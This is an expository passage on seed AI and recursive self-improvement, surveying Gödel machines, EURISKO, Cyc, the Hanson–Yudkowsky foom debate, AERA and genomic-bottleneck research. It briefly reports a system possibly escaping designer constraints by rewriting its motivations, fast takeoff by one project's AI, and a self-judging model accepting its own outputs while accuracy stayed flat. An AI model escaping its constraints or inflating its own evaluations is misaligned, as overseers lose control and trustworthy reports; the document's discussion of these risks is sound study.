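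| Rule | How the networks did | Structure to learn | Apparent randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Quickly learned to predict perfectly | Little | Little |
| 30 | Made no progress | Almost none | Maximal |
| 54 | Improved slowly and kept improving | A lot | Moderate |

All three rules can be written in eight bits and ran for the same number of steps, so they barely differ in algorithmic information. Yet only rule 54 gave the networks much to learn. A sealed seed could therefore produce a lot to learn from, or run for just as long and produce only noise.

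A second experiment compared two ways of predicting rule 54 after 64 steps. Some networks had to give the final row directly, while others wrote out intermediate rows first. With little computing power, the direct networks did better. They absorbed more structure as their computing power grew, probably by learning which shapes travel along the row and what happens when they collide, and this knowledge made up for computing time they didn't have. Above a certain level of computing power, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better, with a much shorter description, probably because they could now apply the eight-bit rule over and over.

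AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by self-play, needed tens of millions of adjustable numbers to play a game with short rules. Finzi and colleagues argue that the computation itself produced the information in those numbers.

The theory behind epiplexity is less developed than the experiments. Finzi and colleagues prove that epiplexity can grow without limit as the data grow, but they guarantee only logarithmic growth, and their proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse. In practice, they estimate epiplexity from how networks improve during training, and one of their two methods typically gives figures several times larger than the other. They also stress that epiplexity counts all structure, whether or not it is useful for a given task. A seed could therefore learn a great deal about colliding shapes without getting any better at redesigning itself.

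### What only observation can supply

A program with no outside input can work out the consequences of what it already has, but not facts that could have been otherwise, such as the height of a mountain or what a particular person had for breakfast. It could list every possible breakfast, but it would have no way to tell which one the person ate.

| Already built in | What more computation can supply | What needs observation |
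|---|---|---|
| The rules of chess | Good openings, the value of each piece | How a particular opponent plays |
| The program's own code | A faster version that gives the same answers | Which tasks its users will bring |
| The equations of fluid flow | How a simulated storm develops | Where the real storm is now |

Information theory has an exact result for the last column, called the data processing inequality. If W is the fact of interest, X is the data a system has and Y is anything it computes from X, then

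I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W),

where I is the number of bits that one thing carries about another. Finzi and colleagues discuss this inequality as one of the results that seem to conflict with practice, because systems do improve by processing data they already have. But for contingent facts there is no conflict. Processing can make the bits a system has about the world easier to use, and cannot add any. Even the 60 bits that a sealed program gains over 10¹⁸ steps record only how long it has been running.

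A sealed system also needs some way to detect its own mistakes. *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a language model trained repeatedly to match its own output must degenerate as the outside signal fades to nothing. The argument doesn't apply to systems that have an outside anchor or that search for the mechanism behind their data, so it covers unchecked imitation but not every closed system. A chess program in a sealed computer can keep improving because the rules determine who won each game, whatever the program predicted.

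### The Gödel machine

The most careful design for a seed that checks its own improvements is the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber named after the logician Kurt Gödel. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. To make such proofs possible, its first version must contain a lot:

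| Part of the initial program | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Initial policy | A way of acting in the world, such as an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm |
| Proof searcher | A program that tries out ways of constructing proofs, with rules of inference and a routine that carries out a proven rewrite |
| Hardware axioms | How each operation changes the machine's memory |
| Reward axioms | Which inputs count as reward or punishment, and what computations and actions cost |
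| Environment axioms | Assumptions about how the world responds to the machine |
| Uncertainty axioms | Arithmetic, probability theory, statistics and rules for handling strings of symbols |
| Initial-state axioms | A description of the machine's starting memory, including its own code |
| Utility axioms | The overall goal, such as the highest expected total reward over its remaining lifetime |

The initial policy deals with the world while the searcher looks for a replacement program together with a proof of the statement

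utility of switching now > utility of carrying on as before.

Carrying on as before includes continuing the search, so the right-hand side already covers every better replacement the searcher might find later. There is therefore no reason to wait once the machine has proved the statement. Schmidhuber shows that, if the axioms are consistent, each such switch is the best available choice for the given goal. The new program may replace any part of the old one, including the proof searcher.

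The machine is close to blank in some respects. It needs no knowledge of any particular task, and its environment axioms may assume only that the world follows some computable probability distribution. But its goal and its description of its own hardware have to be complete and exact from the start. Its proofs are only as reliable as its axioms, so if an environment axiom is false, the machine could prove that a harmful rewrite is useful and carry it out.

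Some good rewrites cannot be proved to be improvements. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the machine has to ignore any rewrite whose value it cannot prove. Yampolskiy adds a related obstacle, Löb's theorem, which implies that such a system cannot prove that everything it proves is true. This makes it hard for the machine to justify trusting a successor that reasons from the same axioms.

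But the main practical problem is speed. The searcher tests short programs that generate proofs, and it gives each a share of computing time equal to its initial probability. If the programming language has K instructions, a program of length l gets a share of K^−l. If that program would take f steps on its own, the search takes about f × K^l steps to complete it. With 64 instructions and a length of 20, the multiplier is 64²⁰, or about 10³⁶. At 10¹⁸ steps a second, the search would last more than 40 billion years, even if the successful program needed only one step.

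Schmidhuber can still call this search optimal because computer scientists often judge an algorithm by how its running time grows with the difficulty of the task. The multiplier doesn't count by that standard because it is the same for easy and hard tasks. He also points out that the machine could find a proof for a faster searcher and install it. It should be easy to prove some things, such as that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth a moment's work. But the original searcher has to find the first proof at its original speed.

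A designer can shorten the search by giving the right kinds of proof a higher initial probability. Each doubling of that probability halves the search time, so 60 bits of good guidance would make the search about 10¹⁸ times faster. This matches the information limit, under which 10¹⁸ steps of computation add only 60 bits. Denis, replying to Mahoney, similarly thought that a fully general problem solver was hopelessly slow and that the remedy was to give it some context, such as knowledge of which problems occur in the real world.

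Schmidhuber remains optimistic. In *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* (2026), he presents the Gödel machine as the mathematically optimal member of a family of methods and says that cheaper computing has made self-improving software practical. Practical systems can drop the demand for proof and test their changes instead, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does.

### How small could a working seed be?

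Yampolskiy asked in 2015 how small a program could be and still start the process of self-improvement, and nobody has answered the question. He calls the smallest such program a "minimal genome" and suggests that if it is very short, brute force might find it. A large computer could list all of the roughly 10¹⁸ programs of 60 bits, but not the roughly 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits. The rules of chess alone take a few thousand bits. Testing the candidates would be harder than listing them, because no general test can show whether an arbitrary program is intelligent.

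He is also unsure how intelligent a seed must be. He guesses roughly human level but doesn't rule out something lower. Even human intelligence may not be enough, since people carry their own "source code" in their DNA and still don't understand how it produces their minds. A squirrel cannot understand a squirrel's brain, and a program might likewise be too simple to understand itself. Making the program more intelligent might not help, because it would probably also become more complicated.

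How large a seed must be also depends on how much time and computing power it has. With unlimited computing power, a few hundred bits might be enough, as in Yudkowsky's simulated universe. A seed that has to produce results within a few years on existing computers would need many more, because its makers would have to build in whatever it had no time to work out.

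## Why did early AI researchers turn against the blank child machine?

Early AI researchers tried to build machines that would learn as a child does, but the machines kept getting stuck. The proposal for the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, which gave AI its name, listed self-improvement among seven problems to study. According to Hall, in the decades that followed, programs that learned from experience could not learn outside an area their designers had defined in advance, while more general programs "learned" only when somebody reprogrammed them.

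Several leading researchers concluded that Turing's notebook of blank sheets was the wrong model, but they disagreed about what it lacked. Douglas Lenat thought it lacked knowledge of the world. Marvin Minsky emphasised ways of representing knowledge, while John McCarthy emphasised expectations about physical objects. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing later, emphasised a complicated architecture.

### How AM and EURISKO ran out of steam

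Lenat wrote the two programs that, in Hall's view, came closest to the kind of learning researchers wanted. AM, from the 1970s, searched for interesting ideas in mathematics. It started with simple concepts about sets and with heuristics, or rules of thumb about what to try next. One kind of heuristic was to look at extreme cases. When AM looked for numbers with unusually few divisors, it arrived at the primes, which have only two.

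After this promising start, AM produced fewer and fewer interesting results. It could invent new concepts but not new heuristics, and the old heuristics suited the simple concepts it had begun with. Its successor, EURISKO, could also rewrite its heuristics, which made it an early attempt at recursive self-improvement. EURISKO became famous for winning tournaments of a war game with tactics that human players had not considered, but it later stalled too.

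Lenat later attributed much of AM's success to Lisp, the programming language he had used. A mathematical concept takes only a few lines of Lisp, and a small change to those lines often produces another meaningful concept. Lisp therefore gave AM useful initial content that nobody had counted. It didn't help in the same way with heuristics, which are longer and usually turn into nonsense after a small change. Solomonoff induction depends on its reference machine in much the same way as AM depended on Lisp.

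### Cyc and the need for knowledge

Lenat's experience with these programs led to a general claim about intelligence. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum 1987, expanded 1991) argued that a program must know a great deal about the world in which it operates to perform a complex task well, which it called the Knowledge Principle. It added the Breadth Hypothesis, which holds that an intelligent system in an unexpected situation needs to fall back on more general knowledge or find an analogy in a distant subject. A nearly blank system lacks the knowledge to do either.

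Lenat began the Cyc project in 1984 to supply that knowledge by hand. He planned to enter enough common sense for the program to learn the rest by reading and asking questions. Even a sentence like "Fred told the waiter he wanted some chips" requires a reader to know that Fred is in a restaurant, that he is probably hungry, that he wants potato chips rather than wood chips, that any typical portion will do, and that the waiter knows all this too. The profile *Doug Lenat* calls the project a twenty-year bet and quotes Lenat's view that anyone with "a 2-10% chance of dramatically affecting the way the world works" should take it.

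The bet on entering knowledge by hand was plausible. Minsky (2005), in *Part VI. Common Sense*, a draft chapter of *The Emotion Machine*, estimated that a person knows perhaps a million things in each important area of life. It is easy to name a dozen such areas but hard to name a hundred, so a machine that reasons like a person might need only a few dozen million items. At one item a minute and 2,000 hours a year per worker, entering 30 million items would take 250 person-years, which is feasible for a large team.

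Minsky also used the psychologist Thomas Landauer's finding that people commit no more than about two bits per second to lasting memory. Over a lifetime this comes to about 4 billion bits, which would fit on a compact disc. Turing had guessed a billion bits for the whole program.

Lenat was wrong about how a machine would get its knowledge. Cyc never reached the point where it could learn most things for itself, while language models acquired a far broader common sense by predicting text. The computer scientist Rich Sutton has argued in "The Bitter Lesson" that hand-built knowledge usually loses to learning.

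But the Knowledge Principle itself has held up well. The systems that overtook Cyc contain much more knowledge than Cyc did. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) surveys 114 studies of self-improvement, which describe language models that revise prompts, write feedback for further training and modify the software around themselves. These systems start with a large part of what people have written down, whereas EURISKO had almost no knowledge beyond the heuristics it rewrote. Their progress doesn't support the idea that self-improvement can do without knowledge, though it also doesn't prove that a program with less knowledge would fail with the same computing power.

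### Why Minsky's baby machines stop learning

Minsky, a founder of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called the child machine a "baby-machine" and described it as an old and popular dream. Several projects had tried to build one, but each program made progress at first and then stopped extending itself. Minsky suspected that the programs usually stopped because they failed to develop good new ways to represent knowledge.

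A baby machine might begin with simple rules of the form "if this happens, do that". No two situations are exactly alike, so it would need an endless supply of such rules unless it could form abstractions. But it cannot easily discover an abstraction that it has no simple way to express. A better representation may also make the machine perform worse at first. Someone who types quickly with two fingers becomes slower on switching to ten, and only gets faster after weeks of practice. A program that keeps a change only if it helps immediately would reject such a switch. Minsky called this obstacle the Investment Principle.

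He gave further reasons why learning tapers off:

- **Credit assignment.** After a success or failure, the machine has to work out which of its many steps were responsible. If it learns too recklessly, it fills up with irrelevant rules.
- **The optimisation paradox.** The better a system already works, the more likely it is that any given change will make it worse.
- **Side effects.** The more the parts of a system interact, the more damage a change to one part can do elsewhere.

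Dividing a system into fairly separate parts limits the side effects of a change, and Minsky thought this might be why animals have organs. In a machine with 100 parts that all affect one another, a change to one part can upset 99 others. If the same parts form ten separate groups of ten, the change can upset only nine. A seed AI would need some protection of this kind before it began to change itself.

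Minsky objected to "starting from scratch", not to baby machines in general. His reason was that human babies seem to be born with intricate ways of learning, including ways to construct new ways to think. He challenged anyone who disagreed to teach a kitten to read, write or do calculus. A kitten can grow up in the same house as a child and never learn any of these, which is good evidence that experience alone is not enough. But a kitten also has a much smaller brain, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from built-in ways of learning.

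Minsky also doubted the two shortcuts that later worked. The first was to extract knowledge from the web. He thought that the web could not teach a machine to make everyday inferences, because people rarely write down what everybody knows. In his example, a children's story, Mary is invited to Jack's party, wonders whether he would like a kite, and shakes her piggy bank, which makes no sound. Readers infer that Mary wants to buy a birthday present and has no money. The second shortcut was to build very large neural networks. He expected these never to develop "much cleverness", because they represent everything as numbers and would lack the concepts needed to understand what the numbers meant.

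Both predictions failed. A story may never state that coins rattle, but what happens next depends on it, so a model that learns to predict many stories can learn that fact. Networks also develop their own internal representations during training, which Minsky said no baby machine had managed to do.

His point about credit assignment has held up better. Engineers usually train networks with a procedure that calculates how a small change to each adjustable number would affect the error, then adjusts every number accordingly. This solves a large part of the credit problem, and engineers build it in. Systems still stall when there is no reliable error signal. Chen and colleagues describe a self-play study in which a model judging its own outputs accepted more and more of them, while their accuracy on a hidden test stayed the same. They also cite a robotics study in which changes to the robot's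 skills repeatedly passed their tests, but the robot never succeeded at the task.

### McCarthy's well-designed child

McCarthy, one of the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop, proposed a program called the Advice Taker in 1958. Hall credits it with inspiring a lot of work on planning and on representing knowledge in logic, but says it never showed the general learning ability McCarthy wanted. By 1979 McCarthy was asking, in a memo titled *Locke*, whether a computer program could get all its information from experience, as the philosopher John Locke thought people do.

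In *The Well-Designed Child*, McCarthy (1997) answered that what a child learns depends on innate mental structure suited to the world the child is born into. In *McCarthy*, a commentary on the preprint, Sparks (2001) quotes him as writing that attempts to build artificial babies had "always failed". McCarthy blamed the designers for letting the machine take only its own sensations for granted.

In slides for a 2007 talk with the same title, McCarthy bet that a machine starting from a blank slate would need a lengthy process just to infer that three-dimensional objects exist. He didn't think any AI system had done it. Solid objects have been around for billions of years, so he saw no reason for each learner to discover them again. He suggested giving a robot child the following, among other things:

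| Built-in structure | Why the child would need it |
|---|---|
| A distinction between appearance and reality | What the senses register changes by the second, while most objects last much longer |
| Lasting three-dimensional objects | A toy still exists when it is out of sight |
| Continuous motion | An object passes through the places between its start and its end |
| Natural kinds | Lemons share properties that the child hasn't discovered yet, so no fixed definition of a lemon will do |
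| Parts and their relations | Many objects consist of parts that can move separately |
| Reasoning back from goals | To do A, the child must first do B, and before that C |
| Focused curiosity | Most of the available information is useless |
| Introspection | Children begin to think about their own thoughts by the age of three |

Discussing curiosity, McCarthy remarked that the saw marks on his office wall contained as much information, in the mathematical sense, as the facts about what was available for lunch. A learner with no preference between the two could spend all its time studying the saw marks.

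McCarthy also suggested a test of whether designers had built in too much. Psychologists had reported that two-month-old babies infer that one object has struck another behind a screen. He wanted a robot baby that could do the same "honestly". It could start with knowledge of collisions and of hidden objects, but it would have to combine the two itself.

McCarthy admitted that he had no design, "just some ideas". His list is a good account of what a young learner has to get right, but it doesn't show that a designer must build all of it in. The early artificial babies also had very little computing power and data, which could explain their failure just as well. Neural networks have since learned much about solid objects from large collections of images and video without such a list. This is evidence against the need to program each item, although the amount of data they used is consistent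 with his guess that a blank learner would have a great deal to learn.

### Physics envy

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) thought that AI still suffered from "blank-slate, tabula-rasa concepts" absorbed from the social sciences. He traced them to what the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides had in 1992 called the Standard Social Science Model, the view that the human mind is a general-purpose learner and that culture supplies nearly all its content. Tooby and Cosmides rejected this view and argued that evolution had built the mind out of many specialised parts.

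He paid most attention to a symptom he called physics envy. Physicists have often found a few equations that explain many phenomena, and he thought AI researchers had spent most of fifty years hoping to do the same for intelligence. They would pick a single feature of the mind, such as that brains work in parallel or that people use deduction, and expect everything else to follow from it. When it didn't, they dropped the idea and tried another.

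One of Yudkowsky's examples was EURISKO, whose results he considered controversial and perhaps mildly exaggerated, but also unprecedented. Later programs rarely reused its self-modifying heuristics, and as far as he could tell, even Lenat's Cyc did not. He guessed that this was because the program was too complicated to rebuild in an afternoon and its code was not open. The methods that spread, such as neural networks and evolutionary search, were ones a programmer could set up without having anything else in place. Yudkowsky thought these methods could be useful tools but would not add up to a mind.

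Yudkowsky's main argument came from genetics. If an eye needed five independent genes, each present in a fifth of the population, only one individual in 5⁵ = 3,125 would have all five and a complete eye. Complicated machinery can therefore work reliably only if nearly every member of a species has all the parts. People notice the small differences that make one person cleverer than another, but overlook the enormous amount of machinery they share. Yudkowsky thought AI needed to reproduce this shared machinery, whose workings are mostly hidden from introspection.

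In Yudkowsky's account, a seed can be primitive and still have a complex architecture. It might contain crude versions of senses, memory, concepts and deliberation that fit together to form "a complete but imbecilic mind". Leaving one of them out could be like removing a person's heart, which kills the person rather than making them slightly less efficient. Yudkowsky accepted that designers might replace some human parts with simpler ones, but he wanted them to find out first what the originals did. He also warned that adding complexity for its own sake is worse than useless.

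The success of neural networks has weakened this critique. Yudkowsky wrote that the early ones deserved comparison with an earthworm's brain at most. Much larger networks, built from many similar layers and trained mainly to predict text, can now write software and discuss almost any subject. This fairly simple method has achieved much more than he expected. The trained network may well be as complicated as he thought a mind must be, but its complexity came mostly from training. The argument from genetics shows that evolution produced a mind with many interdependent parts, but it leaves open whether a designer has to specify them.

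The way engineers use these networks gives Yudkowsky's view some support. Engineers usually surround the model with software that coordinates its tools and actions, which Chen and colleagues call a harness. A working AI agent is therefore more complex than the network inside it.

### Content or architecture?

Someone who rejects the blank slate can still favor either a seed full of knowledge or one with an elaborate design and hardly any knowledge. In late 2008 Yudkowsky argued online with the economist Robin Hanson about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, and much of the argument was about this choice. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts.

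Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that uses each of its tools to improve the others and keeps the results to itself until it can dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart's team. Engelbart proposed using computer tools to build better computer tools in 1962, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the first mouse the public had seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed without becoming radically more productive.

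Hanson doubted that a few more key ideas, or even a glimpse of modern software, would have let the team succeed. He argued that most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually accumulate in a large community of makers and users. If intelligence is like this, it consists mainly of content, and a small project with a clever design would still have to gather that content slowly or get it from others. Hanson was sympathetic to Lenat, as the title of his post "I Heart Cyc" shows.

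Yudkowsky replied that the important thing was how quickly a system's output feeds back into the system. The computer mouse helped Engelbart's engineers but did not change their brains. An AI that improved its own design would be changing the system doing the improving. He cited the human brain as a precedent because it gave one species an enormous advantage over all the others. If architecture matters that much, a small team that found the right one might pull far ahead before anyone could copy it, and what happened to everyone else would depend on its AI's goals.

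Hanson lists "lumpy design" among the things that let one competitor get far ahead of the rest. A design is lumpy when its quality depends more on a few crucial choices than on many small ones. A system could become about a thousand times better through ten choices that each double its ability (2¹⁰ = 1,024), or through 700 insights that each add one per cent (1.01⁷⁰⁰ is about 1,060). A project one step ahead of its rivals would be twice as good in the first case but only one per cent better in the second.

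Language models fit Hanson's view in that most of their abilities depend on content written by an enormous number of people. But a developer can put much of that content into one model in a single training run, rather than gathering insights one at a time. The leading developers are also large, expensive organisations, so they are a poor test of what a small project could do. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes a spectrum in which the present stage is AI agents that delegate work to other agents, and the final stage is agents that design and train their own successors. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about the speed of that final stage.

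### AERA, a small seed that learned to hold an interview

Some researchers accepted that a machine cannot start blank and tried to find out how little it could start with. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013), by Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, including Gödel machine inventor Jürgen Schmidhuber, states at the outset that no system can build itself completely from scratch. It presents a design called AERA, which grows from a small amount of designer-written code that the paper calls a seed.

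Their test system, S1, had to learn how to conduct an interview by watching two people do it. The people saw each other as animated figures on a screen, with a table of objects between them. S1's seed contained:

- four commands: move hand, grab, release and point at;
- categories for what it observed, such as an object's type and colour, speech, and each person's role;
- simple models of what the commands do, for example that a grabbed object moves with the hand;
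- a few goals, such as pleasing the interviewer, which meant getting the interviewer to say "thank you" or ask another question.

For the second experiment, the researchers added models that rewarded the interviewer for getting the other person to speak, and the interviewee for speaking.

S1 learns when a prediction fails or a goal succeeds unexpectedly. It then builds a new model of what caused what and tries it out. A new model starts with a low reliability rating, so it has little influence until evidence supports it, and S1 deletes models that perform badly. Unlike the Gödel machine, AERA needs no proofs. It makes many small changes and discards the ones that turn out badly in practice. The designers did not allow the system to rewrite how it manages its own motivations, because it might then escape the constraints they had set.

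| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the interview | Moving five coloured cubes and spheres | What six everyday objects consist of and how to recycle them |
| Language | A few fixed sentence patterns | 100 words, with no grammar supplied |
| Time spent watching | About 2.5 minutes | About 20 hours |
| Turns observed | About 17 | About 8,000 |
| Errors afterwards | None | None |

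S1 could then take either role. In the first experiment, it learned that it could get an object moved by asking the other person to move it. It also learned to connect "there" with a pointing gesture, and "it" with the object that mattered most to its current goal. In the second, it saw an interviewer interrupt when time was running out. A human later gave deliberately long answers early in the interview, which S1 had never observed. S1 predicted that it would miss the deadline and interrupted.

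This is an impressive result for so small a seed, but S1 also started with much of what McCarthy wanted to build into a robot child. Its architecture already contained mechanisms for learning, planning and directing attention. Commercial speech-recognition software turned sounds into words, and in the second experiment a filter removed everything outside the 100 permitted words. Motion sensors supplied the position of each labelled body part, so S1 didn't have to learn from raw images that people have hands.

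The test was also narrow. The people in the first experiment were two of the system's developers, and S1 later held its interviews with one of the people it had watched. The researchers counted errors by inspecting videos. S1's behaviour was somewhat simpler than the humans', and the experiments did not test whether it understood anything about recycling beyond the sentences it used. The harder interview took about 480 times as much observation as the easier one, which the researchers attribute to the much larger number of possible sentences. They said it was too early to claim the design would scale.

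They also reported that S1 had trouble with causes it could not observe directly, and that it had no curiosity, so it could not invent an experiment to fill a gap in its knowledge. They had tried starting the learning with exploratory movements, but this required designers to inject hand-made goals at the right moments, so they did not allow it in S1.

It is doubtful that S1 improved itself recursively. Chen and colleagues would test such a claim by giving an earlier and a later version of the improvement procedure the same starting system and budget, and comparing the results. They found 26 recent studies that claim a better improvement procedure, but only four made that comparison. Nivel and colleagues did not make it. They had built functions that would let AERA model and manage its own operation, but S1 did not use them for this. S1 acquired a great deal of new content through learning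 machinery its designers had supplied, which makes it closer to Turing's child machine than to a seed AI.

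## Are human babies and other newborn animals blank slates?

Turing supposed that a child's brain starts with little in it, while Minsky and McCarthy thought it starts with a great deal. Biologists can now put an upper limit on how much a child inherits, because they know the size of the human genome.

### What fits into a genome

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, the chemical letters of DNA. There are four kinds, so each letter carries at most 2 bits, and the whole genome carries at most 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between them. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador explains in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) that picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so listing the target of every synapse would take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. That is roughly 600,000 times what the genome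 can hold, even if none of the genome were needed for the rest of the body.

The genome of a very small animal could list every connection between its neurons. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table of every possible connection has 302² = 91,204 entries, and the worm's genome can hold about 200 million bits. The human genome is too small for such a list, so human genes have to contain rules for growing a brain, such as which chemical markers guide a nerve fibre to its target and which small circuits to repeat.

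A baby's initial content is not necessarily negligible next to what it learns, because a short rule can determine a very long list. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size, and a short program can specify perfect chess play. The arithmetic shows that the inherited part of the brain's design is compressed, but it doesn't measure how much that part can do once the brain has grown.

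The human genome's 775 megabytes is more than six times the billion bits that Turing guessed a complete adult mind would take. If only one per cent of the genome affected the design of the brain, that would still be 62 million bits, about as much as the text of a dozen novels. Nobody knows the true share, and genome size is a poor guide to it, since the marbled lungfish has more than 40 times as much DNA as a human.

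The number of bits also doesn't measure how hard they were to find. Evolution selected among variations in quadrillions of animals over hundreds of millions of years. A programmer could type 62 million bits fairly quickly, but would first have to know which bits to type.

### Zador's case against pure learning

Zador argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and that clever learning explains much less of it than AI researchers tend to assume. Spiders are born ready to hunt, and a colt can walk within hours of birth. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of very different shapes, and a mouse raised by another species still digs like its biological parents.

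He also doubts that children learn from labelled examples, as most neural networks did at the time. One system for answering questions about pictures was trained on more than 10 million of them. A child would have to ask a question roughly every three seconds, day and night, to get that many answers in her first year.

Evolution should favour inherited skills wherever they work. If one species performs at 98 per cent of its adult level at birth and another starts at 50 per cent and needs a month to catch up, more of the first species will survive that month. Learning helps when the world varies too much for inherited skills alone to be enough. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local fruit trees are.

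On this view, training an artificial network from random numbers combines two processes that are separate in nature. Evolution is a slow outer loop that adjusts the genome over generations, and learning is a fast inner loop within one lifetime. (The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has likewise compared pretraining with evolution.) A child needs less data than a network, but the child starts with much that evolution has already built in. The comparison is therefore misleading as evidence that the network is inefficient or that a blank learner can manage with little data.

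The argument is strong for spiders and mice but weaker for humans, who, as Zador says, spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal. He wrote in 2019 that networks could not approach a four-year-old's language or common sense. Language models that started from random weights have since surpassed that level, though they trained on far more words than any child hears. So these abilities don't require an animal's inheritance, but learning them from as little experience as a child has may require it.

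### Growing a large network from a small one

Zador calls the limited capacity of the genome the "genomic bottleneck". In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), he and three colleagues tested how much ability can pass through such a bottleneck. They used a large neural network to perform a task and a much smaller one to serve as its genome. The small network receives the labels of two neurons in the large one and returns the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair of neurons produces the whole large network.

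The researchers trained the two networks in alternation:

1. Give the large network random connection strengths and train it briefly on the task.
2. Train the small network to reproduce the strengths that result. It is too small to memorise them all, so it has to find regularities.
3. Rebuild the large network from the small one, and go back to training it on the task.

The researchers ran this cycle 500 times for handwritten digit recognition. The large network had 636,010 adjustable numbers, and the small networks that generated it had 1,973 in total, a 322-fold compression. The researchers then measured how well a freshly generated network performed before any training of its own.

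| Task | Compression | Performance before any training | Ordinary network after full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% correct | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% correct | 98% |
| Colour photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% correct | 89% |
| BeamRider, a video game | 492-fold | Almost the fully trained level | About twice its starting score |
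| HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal | 4.9-fold | Close to the final level | Runs, often by odd methods |

A network with random connection strengths gets about 10 per cent right on the digits and the photographs. When Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the generated strengths for the digits, accuracy also fell to about 10 per cent, so the ability depended on which neurons the strong connections joined. In BeamRider, performance before training remained excellent up to about 3,500-fold compression.

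The inherited ability made a network perform better at the start but didn't help it learn faster. From its higher starting point, the network for photographs improved along the same curve as one that had started from random numbers. A genome for digits slowed learning on a new task, recognising clothes, but a genome for photographs helped with house numbers, cutting the training from about 20 passes through the data to one. Most of the reusable content was in the first layers, which respond to simple visual features, while the last two layers hindered learning.

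Compression also changed how the simulated cheetah moved. Ordinary training often produced a cheetah that tumbled on its head or slid on its back, which earned as much reward as running. Cheetahs controlled by compressed networks ran normally, and they adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by half. Shuvaev and colleagues think the bottleneck excluded peculiar solutions that work only under one set of conditions.

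These results make it plausible that a genome could carry elaborate skills. They don't show that the human genome does, because the compression in the experiments was far below 600,000-fold and the tasks were far narrower than a child's. The method also copies what each generation has learned back into the genome, which biological evolution cannot do directly. The small network came from hundreds of rounds of training on the task, so a seed AI could inherit such a compact skill only after some other system had learned it.

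The idea also works for networks with memory. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) trained networks to report whether the last *n* digits of a binary sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. Their network grew by adding copies of one module. With 80 neurons per module, each new link between modules had 80 × 80 = 6,400 connection strengths. A small generator network supplied the strengths for all the links, and the number of trained values hardly rose as the task got harder. When the modules were small, the generated networks also withstood random damage better than those trained directly.

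### What newborns seem to know

Elizabeth Spelke, a developmental psychologist at Harvard, has spent decades testing what infants understand before anyone could have taught them. In *Précis of What Babies Know*, Spelke (2023) argues that infants have at least six systems of "core knowledge", covering places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry. These systems work automatically and deal with abstract properties. The object system, for example, represents things as solid and as moving along continuous paths.

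In one of the experiments behind this claim, reported in *Newborn Infants Perceive Abstract Numbers*, Izard, Sann and colleagues (2009) played newborns sequences of syllables and showed them pictures of objects. A baby might hear syllables in groups of 12 and then see either 4 or 12 objects. The babies looked longer at pictures whose number matched the sounds. A syllable and a shape have almost nothing in common that a newborn could perceive, so the researchers think the babies were responding to number itself. Newborns' sense of number is crude, since they could not tell 4 from 8. By six months, infants can distinguish numbers in a ratio of two to one.

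A newborn has already heard speech in the womb, so experiments on animals can give cleaner evidence. The psychologist Eleanor Gibson and her colleagues raised rats in the dark and put them on a platform with a shallow step on one side and what looked like a steep drop on the other. A sheet of glass made both sides safe. The rats avoided the drop the first time they saw it. Cats raised in the dark walked onto both sides at first, but began to avoid the drop as their vision improved over the next few days. They had walked over the glass without falling, so if they learned only from experience, they should have learned that the drop was harmless.

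Core knowledge has odd gaps. Four-month-olds who see the two ends of a rod sticking out from behind a block don't seem to expect a single rod unless the ends move together. Ten-month-olds who see a toy duck and a shoe appear in turn from behind a screen show no surprise when the screen is removed and only one of them is there. Infants therefore seem to have two items on McCarthy's list for a robot child, lasting objects and continuous motion, but they make little use of what kind of thing an object is.

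Knowledge present at birth isn't necessarily written in the genes. Before a mouse's eyes open, waves of activity in its retina simulate the flow of images it will later see when it moves. Spelke suggests that similar activity might prepare the brain for solid objects. If so, a fetus learns about the world partly from training data that its own body generates. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) reports a similar effect in artificial networks.

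Claims about innate social judgement need more caution. In a well-known 2007 study, infants preferred a character who helped another up a hill to one who got in the way. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) describes an attempt by 37 laboratories to repeat it. The analysis included 567 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months, some of whom saw a version in which the object being pushed was inanimate. Among those who saw the social version, 49.34 per cent chose the helper, about the rate expected by chance. The result doesn't affect the evidence on objects or number, but it removes one reason to think that babies are born with a preference for good behaviour.

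### What a network can learn from one child's recordings

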